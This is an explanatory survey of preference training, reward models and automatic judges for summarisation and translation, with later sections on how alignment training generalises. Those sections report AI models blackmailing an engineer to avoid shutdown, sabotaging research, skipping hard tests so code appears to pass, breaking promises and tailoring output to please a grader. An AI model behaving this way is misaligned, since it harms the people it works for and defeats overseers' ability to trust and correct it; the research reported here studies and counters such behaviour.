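Summaries that people like can still be inaccurate. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the original, such as a claim about patients in general based on a finding about the patients in one trial. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries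 as in human-written ones.

Asking the models for accuracy did not solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Preference training could be one cause. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to expressions of doubt, and the qualifications in a scientific abstract look much like doubt. But Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this explanation, and the models differed in many other ways. People who have not read the source cannot notice a missing qualification, so their comparisons of summaries are unlikely to correct such omissions.

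### Learned metrics as reward models

Developers of translation systems, unlike those working on summarisation, had years of human scores for machine translations from WMT, which researchers had used to train metrics such as COMET and MetricX. Some versions of these metrics need no reference translation, so they can serve directly as reward models. Training a policy on such a metric therefore uses human feedback indirectly, since the raters judged other systems' translations.

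Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) used metrics in this way in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. For each source sentence they took three translations: the human reference, one from GPT-4 and one from their own 13-billion-parameter model. Two reference-free metrics scored all three, and the researchers marked the highest-scoring translation as preferred and the lowest as rejected. The reference could lose, and often did. They then trained their model with this loss:

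loss = −log σ(β log π(preferred) − β log π(rejected)) − log π(preferred)

The first term is the DPO loss without the starting model, so training does not require a second copy of the network in memory. But nothing in this term keeps the policy close to the starting model, and the term can fall even if both translations become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The second term prevents this by rewarding the policy for imitating the preferred translation.

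Trained on only about 22,000 sentence pairs, the model matched or beat GPT-4 and earlier WMT winners on learned metrics, including the two used to choose the training pairs. To check for bias towards those two metrics, Xu and colleagues repeated the training with pairs chosen using each metric alone, and the model still improved on the other. But both metrics belong to the COMET family, so they may share the same weaknesses. *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task* (Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter model with synthetic data.

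*MT-R1-Zero* (2025) used reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs, and let the model reason before translating. Its developers tried BLEU, a learned metric, and a mixture of the two as rewards. Training on BLEU raised BLEU scores most, and training on the learned metric raised scores on learned metrics most, so which system scored best depended partly on the reward the developers had chosen.

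Other specialised models of 2025 also combined several stages of training. *Tower+* describes models with 2, 9 and 72 billion parameters that went through further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Earlier fine-tuning for translation had often weakened models' general abilities, roughly the reverse of the alignment tax, and the developers wanted to avoid this. They reported that their smaller models often translated better than larger general ones, including GPT-4o. *Seed-X*, from ByteDance, reported that a model with 7 billion parameters performed about as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 across 28 languages. ByteDance used human evaluation as well as metrics, which strengthens the result.

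### What people preferred at WMT

The annual WMT competition compares the two kinds of system better, because its organisers run the human evaluation and use new texts. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 won most often in the human evaluation, followed by a general model from OpenAI. Conventional translation engines scored below the large language models.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) presented an automatic ranking a few months before the human results came out. The organisers warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own translations, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

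WMT (2026) again used human raters, who marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. Some source texts were transcripts of videos, which raters could watch. Many came with instructions, for example about formality, and raters considered whether the translation followed them. The task was therefore closer to general instruction following than in earlier competitions.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the human scores for 16 language pairs from the released data. New human translations came first, although only six of the pairs had any. Machine translations corrected by people came second when the average gave equal weight to each document, and eighth when it gave equal weight to each segment.

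The team compared its own entry with six leading systems on the same segments. Based on the published gaps, Gemini 3.1 Pro, TRIVE, Wayfinder and Lumen averaged between 82 and 83 points, while UvA-MT and GPT-5.5 averaged between 80 and 81.

Judging by their descriptions, most of these systems rely little on specialised training. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are general models, and UvA-MT combines two other general models without training them further. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) lists TRIVE as a translation agent and Wayfinder as an "agentic ensemble". Lumen is the exception, as its paper's title describes "quality-aware training" and specialisation in following translation instructions. Specialised training can therefore still produce a system as good as the best general ones, but it no longer gives a clear lead.

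### When a metric chooses the translation

Kanojia and colleagues wanted to create references for language pairs that had none, not to win. They assembled the references from the output of seven models. Two were general models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other five had openly available weights and included two dedicated translation models, Google's TranslateGemma and Tencent's HY-MT. For each document, the team's program chose a translation mainly by its score on MetricX, which estimates the amount of error on a scale from 0 to 25. WMT's raters then scored the chosen translations without knowing how the team had picked them, so the entry became an unplanned test of the metric.

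| Model | MetricX, all its translations (lower is better) | Human score, chosen translations |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower+ (9 billion parameters) | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya Expanse | 12.53 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 62.6 |

TranslateGemma got the best MetricX score of all the models, but raters scored its translations about 25 points below those of the two general models. Google had trained TranslateGemma with reinforcement learning on several rewards, including a version of MetricX. One would expect this pattern if training had improved the model's MetricX scores more than its translations.

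Two other causes probably contributed. TranslateGemma and HY-MT ran with their own standard prompts, which left out the instructions that raters were checking. Raters also saw only translations that the program had chosen. As with the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied, choosing the translation with the best score favours those that the metric overrates, even if the model never trained on that metric.

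The difficulty of the documents does not explain the gap. On segments where the program chose an open model's translation, the entry averaged 65.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 82.5. On segments where it chose a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the entry averaged 81.4 and Gemini 82.8. The difference between the two groups was larger on speech transcripts, where the entry averaged 52.5 in the first group and 80.1 in the second.

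The team also grouped the documents by which kind of model MetricX rated highest, regardless of the program's final choice. Where an open model was rated highest, the entry scored 69.8 and Gemini scored 80.8. Where GPT-5.5 or Gemini was rated highest, the entry scored 83.1 and Gemini scored 84.3.

An earlier version of the program made the cruder mistake of choosing some translations in the wrong language. It combined the rankings from MetricX and a COMET metric, and these metrics scored fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations. Language identification software flagged the chosen translations for 154 of 3,277 documents, but nine of these were false alarms because it misidentified Indonesian as Malay. Of 198 translations into Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of 198 into Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian.

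The team corrected this with a penalty. The program first expressed each candidate's metric score as F, the number of standard deviations above the average for that document. If the language software identified the wrong language with confidence p, the program used this score instead:

new score = F − 3p

Suppose a Russian candidate scores 1.8 standard deviations above average and a Kazakh one 1.5. If the software gives a 90% probability that the first is Russian, the penalty lowers that candidate's score to 1.8 − 2.7 = −0.9, and the selector picks the Kazakh translation. The penalty removed every wrong-language choice. Without it, the same selector would have picked 162 wrong-language documents, and the MetricX score for the whole set would have been slightly better.

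This repair worked because a separate program could detect the fault, but no comparable program can detect a fluent mistranslation. The team tested three metrics against the previous year's human scores, and each picked the better of two translations only 56% to 58% of the time. The metrics are better at telling usable translations from broken ones, but that ability is rarely useful for systems in 2026.

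### Language models as judges

Many developers have responded by replacing learned metrics with general language models as judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses general models both to translate and to judge. Each of two models translates a text and then revises its translation seven times. A judge compares every pair of each model's eight versions and chooses a winner or declares a tie.

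Judges often favour whichever translation comes first, so the system asks about each pair twice, in both orders. If S[i, j] is 1 when version i beats j, −1 when it loses and 0 for a tie, the score of version i is:

score(i) = sum over j of S[i, j] − sum over j of S[j, i]

A judge that always picks the first translation gives S[i, j] = 1 and S[j, i] = 1, which cancel out. Reversing the order of the translations changed the verdict for about 17% of pairs when GPT-5.4 was the judge, and for about half when Gemini 2.5 Flash was.

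The researchers tested judges and metrics on eight translations of each text, which people had scored in 2025. The table shows the share of translation pairs that each judge or metric ranked correctly minus the share it ranked incorrectly, and how often its first choice matched the raters'. Guessing would score about 0 on the first measure and 12.5% on the second.

| Judge or metric | Right minus wrong, English–Chinese | First choice correct | Right minus wrong, English–Russian | First choice correct |
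|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning | 23.1 | 17.7% | 30.8 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 22.6 | 22.2% | 29.7 | 35.5% |
| MetricX-24, largest version | 2.3 | 18.2% | 6.4 | 17.5% |

The language models ranked pairs of translations much better than the metric did. They were also better at picking the best Russian translation, but not clearly better at picking the best Chinese one. With about 200 texts per language, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance. People also disagree about translations of similar quality, so no judge could score close to 100.

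In the competition, UvA-MT scored slightly above GPT-5.5 and about two points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. UvA-MT used different models from the same families, so these comparisons do not isolate the benefit of the judging.

Language models can also supply training signals, as they did for Cohere's translation model. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, built it from the same foundation as the company's general model, Command A+. In their tests, a language model judge agreed with human judgments on 51.0% of pairs of translations, counting ties, compared with 44.9% for xCOMET, a learned metric, and 43.7% for a version of BLEU, so they used such judges throughout.

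The study's most effective preference data came from correcting the model's mistakes. The model translated a text, a second model marked the errors and a third corrected them, for up to ten rounds. The original translation became the rejected answer and the corrected version the preferred one. Because the two differ mainly where the model went wrong, DPO can penalise those errors without discouraging the rest of the translation.

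| After this stage | Score from a language model judge, 14 languages |
|---|---|
| General supervised fine-tuning | 71.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning for translation | 76.2 |
| DPO | 80.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge's score as reward | 80.0 |
| Short second round of DPO | 81.8 |

Reinforcement learning made translations more faithful to the source overall but worse in a few languages with little training data. The researchers attributed the decline to the judge, which was weak in those languages. The second round of DPO focused on the languages and skills that had got worse.

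These scores may exaggerate the gains, as learned metrics do, because Cohere used language model judges both to train the specialised model and to evaluate it. On WMT's 2026 texts, another such judge gave the specialised model 83.6 and Command A+ 76.5. On older, easier texts, Command A+ scored slightly higher on xCOMET, at 81.0 to 80.6. The researchers argue that these small xCOMET differences mostly reflect the metric's bias towards certain wording, since serious errors have become rare. That is plausible, but human scores for the two models would be more convincing.

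### Which skills need their own feedback

General training now seems to be enough for news summaries and ordinary translation between major languages. Developers still benefit from collecting separate feedback for a task when it has requirements that general comparisons rarely test, or when the usual judges are unreliable.

Following a glossary is an example of the first kind. A company may insist on one translation of a product name even when another is equally correct. General raters have no reason to prefer either, so a model cannot learn the rule from their choices.

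Kocmi and colleagues built preference pairs to teach a model to follow a glossary. They took a reference translation and had a language model replace some terms with equally good alternatives. For example, if a German reference translates "branch office" as "Filiale", the new version might use "Zweigstelle". The prompt then includes a glossary that lists "Zweigstelle", which makes the new version the preferred answer. Because the two translations are otherwise the same, the model can learn only to follow the glossary. Half of the glossaries also contained terms that did not occur in the source, so that the model would not learn to copy every entry into its translation.

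| Test | Command A+ (general) | North Small Translate | Gemma 4 31B (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the required terms | 68.7 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| Preserving web and data formats | 73.7 | 93.7 | 95.1 |
| WMT 2026 texts, language model judge | 76.5 | 83.6 | 79.5 |

Specialised training greatly improved the first two skills, but Google's Gemma 4, a general model with 31 billion parameters, did slightly better on both. A program can check whether a term appears or whether a web page's code is intact, so developers can train these skills without asking people to judge translations. A model that follows instructions well may not need special training for them.

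Tone, formality and idioms are harder to check. Cohere found its model's weaknesses in these areas only through human evaluation, then created training data for each. For formality, it collected authentic formal and informal texts in eight languages and translated them into English. The model could then learn to produce the original text when given the English version and an instruction about formality.

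New human judgments are most needed for languages with little training data. Metrics gave high scores to Russian text that should have been Kazakh, and using Cohere's judge made translations worse in languages it handled poorly. In both cases the automatic judge was least reliable where the translation model most needed improvement, and more training against the same judge would not have corrected the mistakes.

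To catch these errors in scientific summaries, raters would have to compare each summary with its source, as Peters and Chin-Yee did, and check that its conclusions are no broader than the original's. That takes much longer than choosing the summary that reads better.

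## How far preference training reaches beyond what people judged

Raters can compare only a tiny share of the outputs a general model will produce. Developers count on the training to carry over to everything else, including languages the raters never read, users unlike the raters, and work too long or difficult to judge quickly. There is good evidence that it does in some of these cases and little evidence in others.

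### French stories and Python questions

InstructGPT's training data was almost entirely in English and included few prompts about code. Ouyang and colleagues still found that the model could sometimes follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs. One prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with more story prompts in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Another prompt shows a short Python program and asks what one of its lists is for. GPT-3 replied with multiple-choice answers, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct.

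The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and gave no success rates, so the examples show that instruction following can generalise, but not how often it does. InstructGPT also sometimes answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

This fits OpenAI's description of the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. InstructGPT got better at following French instructions but worse at French translation, a loss known as an alignment tax.

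In *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested transfer between languages directly. They trained a reward model on comparisons in one language and used it to score outputs in another, for both summarisation and open-ended dialogue. In the best cases, people preferred the resulting outputs to those of a model without preference training more than 70% of the time. A reward model trained on a different language from the outputs sometimes gave better results than one trained on the same language.

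A multilingual language model probably represents a summary and its translation in similar ways, so a reward model that learns to penalise English summaries for missing the main point can do the same in German. A reward model trained in another language may also be harder to exploit through quirks of wording, since a phrase that raters liked in English may have no German equivalent. Both explanations assume that the underlying model handles the target language well. An automatic judge that doesn't can prefer the wrong text, as the translation metrics did when they scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh.

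### Better on unfamiliar inputs, but less varied

Human feedback on Reddit summaries had also improved summaries of news articles. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of transfer more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained summarisation models on Reddit posts and evaluated them on news articles, and they evaluated instruction-following models on prompts that combined several instructions. RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on new inputs, and its advantage tended to grow as those inputs became less like the training data.

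Along with this improvement, RLHF made outputs less varied. Several outputs sampled for the same input were much more alike after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. On some measures, even outputs for different inputs were more alike.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain this. Suppose the starting model writes two summaries equally often, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a gap of 0.2 means raters would prefer the first only 55% of the time. But at β = 0.05, the value OpenAI used for Reddit summaries, the best policy writes the first exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 55, times as often as the second.

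A lack of variety in a model's outputs hardly matters to someone who wants one good summary. It matters more for stories and brainstorming, a large part of what InstructGPT's customers asked for, because ten nearly identical ideas are not much use.

### New raters from the same pool

A reward model should also predict the choices of people whose comparisons it has never seen. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained five reward models, each on comparisons from four of the groups. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the groups they were trained on, and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out. Guessing would be right half the time, so the models' advantage over chance was about an eighth smaller for the raters left out.

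A separate group of raters, who had produced no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the original 40 raters did, so the model had not simply learned the habits of those 40 people. The separate raters had not taken the screening test, but they still agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the original raters did.

But both sets of raters came from the same vendors. The raters in the five groups had also passed the same test, which favoured candidates who ranked outputs as the researchers did, and they shared instructions and a chat room. Most of the people who produced the training data were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Raters from one pool can agree closely with each other and still differ from people outside it. The researchers called the experiment preliminary and said it left open how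 the models would do with broader groups of users, or on questions where people disagree.

Studies of broader groups suggest that the choice of raters matters. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people than its earlier models were. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. The researchers steered many conversations towards values and controversial subjects, where they expected disagreement. Which models were rated highest depended partly on who rated them.

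The usual method handles such disagreement poorly, because the reward model gives each answer a single score for everyone. As in the calculation with the two summaries, if 55% of raters prefer one kind of answer and 45% the other, the policy may give almost everyone the first kind. Nearly half of the users would then hardly ever get the answer they prefer, even though the reward model predicted the raters' choices as well as possible.

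### Summarising a book nobody has read

Some outputs are hard for anyone to judge. To compare two summaries of a novel, a rater would first have to read the novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated that each judgment collected this way would cost more than 50 times as much as one collected with their own method.

Their method divides the task until each part is easy to judge. A program cuts the book into short passages, and a model summarises each one. The program then joins the summaries of neighbouring passages, typically 10 to 13, and the same model summarises the result. This continues until one summary of the whole book remains. Books of hundreds of thousands of words needed about four layers of summaries. Since a passage from the middle of a book makes little sense alone, the model also sees earlier summaries from the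 same layer, as many as fit in its 2,048-token input.

Training used the Reddit project's method, except that raters also wrote the example summaries. At every layer, raters saw only the text the model had been given, either a passage of the book or a set of shorter summaries, so none of them had to read the whole book to provide training data.

The researchers started with passages from the openings of books, because higher-level summaries depend on decent summaries of the passages beneath them. After training on only these passages and the first summary built from them, the model could summarise entire books, even though raters had judged only small parts of that task.

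For the final test, people did read the books. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), they gave a score of 6 out of 7 to about 5% of the best model's summaries, roughly the average for human-written summaries, and a score of 5 to about 15%. The rest scored lower, and Wu and colleagues found that they often left out important details or missed the broader context.

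The summaries of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* illustrate the difference. The best human-written summary begins with his schooldays in Hawaii and follows him to the presidency. The best one from the model trained with reinforcement learning starts with the 2008 election and then lists policies and crises, from health care to the killing of Osama bin Laden. The best one from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning breaks off to introduce a woman called Laura, who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

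Some of these faults probably come from dividing the task. If a clue in chapter 2 matters only in chapter 30, the rater judging the summary of chapter 2 has no reason to favour a summary that includes it. If that summary omits the clue, no later layer can restore it. Even if each layer kept an important detail 80% of the time, the detail would survive four layers only 41% of the time. Training could not correct this, because it rewarded each small summary separately, regardless of how the book's final summary turned out.

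### Answers that a program can check

Raters face a similar problem in mathematics and programming, since wrong proofs and faulty programs can look convincing. But developers can avoid using raters in both subjects, and now rely heavily on verifiable rewards instead.

One reason to use checks is their low cost. The other is that, unlike a learned reward, they do not become less accurate when the policy starts writing unusual outputs, so training can continue for much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that the company avoided neural reward models for its first reasoning model because a policy may exploit them during large-scale training. With rewards only for correct answers and the right format, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

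These rewards do not cover everything people care about. DeepSeek's first model often wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final version, the company added a reward for keeping to one language and, for general requests, used reward models trained on preferences. Policies can also pass a check by cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding model that marks difficult tests to be skipped, so that the program reports no failures even though the code does not work.

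### Written criteria for open-ended answers

No program can check whether medical advice is balanced or whether a plan is sensibly cautious. For such answers, developers increasingly write down what a good response should contain and have a language model check each point. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes an OpenAI dataset of this kind that covers 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 areas including health, law and engineering.

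In one example, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and says the assistant earlier cited a clinical trial that they can't find. According to the criteria, a good answer clearly retracts the claim, invents no further citations, distinguishes evidence on Crohn's disease from evidence on ulcerative colitis, and offers only claims the user can check. If the four criteria counted equally, an answer that failed only to distinguish the evidence on the two diseases would score 0.75.

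A rater comparing two answers to this question might easily choose the longer or more confident one. Criteria make the missing citation harder to overlook, and an expert can write them once instead of judging every answer. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Criteria split the judgment into smaller parts, much as dividing books into passages splits the text.

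The weaknesses are similar too. A policy gets no reward for a quality that nobody listed, and it may learn to mention every item on the list without answering well. The grader can also be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion. Criteria extend human judgment to more answers, but only on the qualities their writers expected to matter.

### Safe in conversation, blackmail with tools

Language models now also act as agents that read email, run programs and send messages. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies faced fictional workplace dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this.

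They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training. Nearly all of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF data from conversations without tool use. That had been enough for models that people used mostly for chat, but it did not carry over to agents. The researchers think that where the training gave the model little guidance, it fell back on patterns from pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

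To remedy this, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and trained the model on responses in which the AI did not. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Size of dataset (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
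|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger version of the previous dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset had surprisingly little effect, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the tests. The researchers had chosen its examples using a language model as judge. Choosing them with Anthropic's preference model, the reward model from its RLHF training, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this model had not learned what good behaviour looked like in such situations, which would give it the same gap as the policy.

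Explaining the reasons for an action helped much more than showing the action. The last row is the most informative because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, which is very different from an agent deciding whether to blackmail someone. Models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests improved on the tests but not on broader audits of their behaviour. The model trained to give advice did best on the audits overall.

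In one experiment, training on texts about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations improved behaviour on the tests too, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

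Most of these experiments used imitation rather than comparisons, on two smaller models and a limited set of tests, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF. They also don't show that Anthropic has solved the problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose most direct training also stayed narrow and who had to try many datasets to find the ones with broader effects.

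### Evidence for broad good behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues make the strongest case that the effects of training on good behaviour can spread. They trained one model on OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks, and another on the same mixture with 5% of it replaced by conversations graded against written criteria. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety, honesty and usefulness, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and it was significantly worse on three.

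The researchers then restricted the added 5% to conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. When they instead left out conversations about health and science, the model improved on ten health tests. So overlap in subject matter cannot explain the results.

Some findings suggest that a model has general tendencies that affect its behaviour in many areas. Earlier research had found the same thing with bad behaviour. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, went on to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The scores of OpenAI's models on different alignment tests have a weak positive correlation, about 0.11 on average, so a general tendency to behave well, if there is one, explains only part of what these tests measure.

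Another possible explanation for the gains is that the model became better at working out what a grader would reward, which might improve its results on all of these tests without making it any more honest. The drop in cheating on programming tasks is some evidence against this, since cheating earns reward if nobody notices. So is the model's greater resistance when the researchers later trained it to give unsafe medical advice, though they say the cause of this resistance needs more study.

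### Learning to please the grader

A policy can earn its reward for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues recall a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The policy rewarded for reaching the coin had learned to run to the right. Similarly, a language model might learn to give whatever answer it expects its grader to reward, which would look like helpfulness as long as the grader rewarded helpful answers.

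To tell the two apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made the grader and the developer want opposite things. They created two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

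grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate when the grader dislikes them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developer would have a negative gap. With only one copy, the researchers could not have ruled out that the documents made the model more likely to use comprehensions just by mentioning them.

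They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. On three features of coding style, the gap tended to grow during the run. When the documents contrasted other parties, such as users and developers, the gaps stayed close to zero.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. Late in the training run, whether the model kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finished work, much more than it had early in the run.

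The measure also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. The average gap was 86 points for an open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a second model, which cheating had affected less deeply.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from one run at one company. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its training on checkable rewards, and did not find it. The difference might come from the length or variety of the training, or from the models' capabilities. Still, training on checkable rewards does not seem to automatically make a model try to please its grader. It is also uncertain how much ordinary preference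 training encourages this behaviour, because the o3 run was not a typical RLHF run and neither experiment isolated the effect of human comparisons.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

Kutasov and colleagues recommend more varied training because it helps good behaviour carry over. Theoretical work suggests that variety could also help a model learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a simpler model, in which greater variety can make up for a lower starting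 probability of reasoning about reward.

A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a policy has a narrow habit for each kind of task, and also a general strategy of working out what the grader wants, which starts out a million times less likely than any of the habits. Each time a strategy earns a reward, training multiplies its weight by 1.1, and there are 200 rewards. With only one kind of task, the habit and the general strategy grow equally, so the general strategy remains a million times less likely.

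With ten kinds of task, each habit applies to only 20 of the 200 rewards, while the general strategy applies to all of them. The strategy's likelihood relative to each habit grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁸⁰, or about 28 million, so it ends up 28 times as likely. Real training is much messier, and a general strategy may not work equally well everywhere, but the calculation shows how varied tasks can favour a strategy that was extremely rare at first.

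However, varied training would favour a strategy of trying to help the user in the same way as one of pleasing the grader, if both earned the same rewards. It therefore makes narrow habits less likely but doesn't determine which general strategy replaces them. That depends on how likely each strategy was to begin with and on how their rewards differ when the grader makes mistakes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this combination of starting probabilities and selection to updating a prior belief on evidence.

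Developers can influence the starting point. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how a model should behave before giving them examples of good behaviour to imitate. Two models given the same examples could end up with different values if their documents differed. This may also be why Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs still had an effect after reinforcement learning.

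Researchers cannot tell from good test scores which strategy a model has learned, especially if the model recognises the test. The model's written reasoning is only a partial guide. Højmark and colleagues note that models can act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more of its effort into monitoring models' internal activity for misbehaviour that doesn't appear in their written reasoning.
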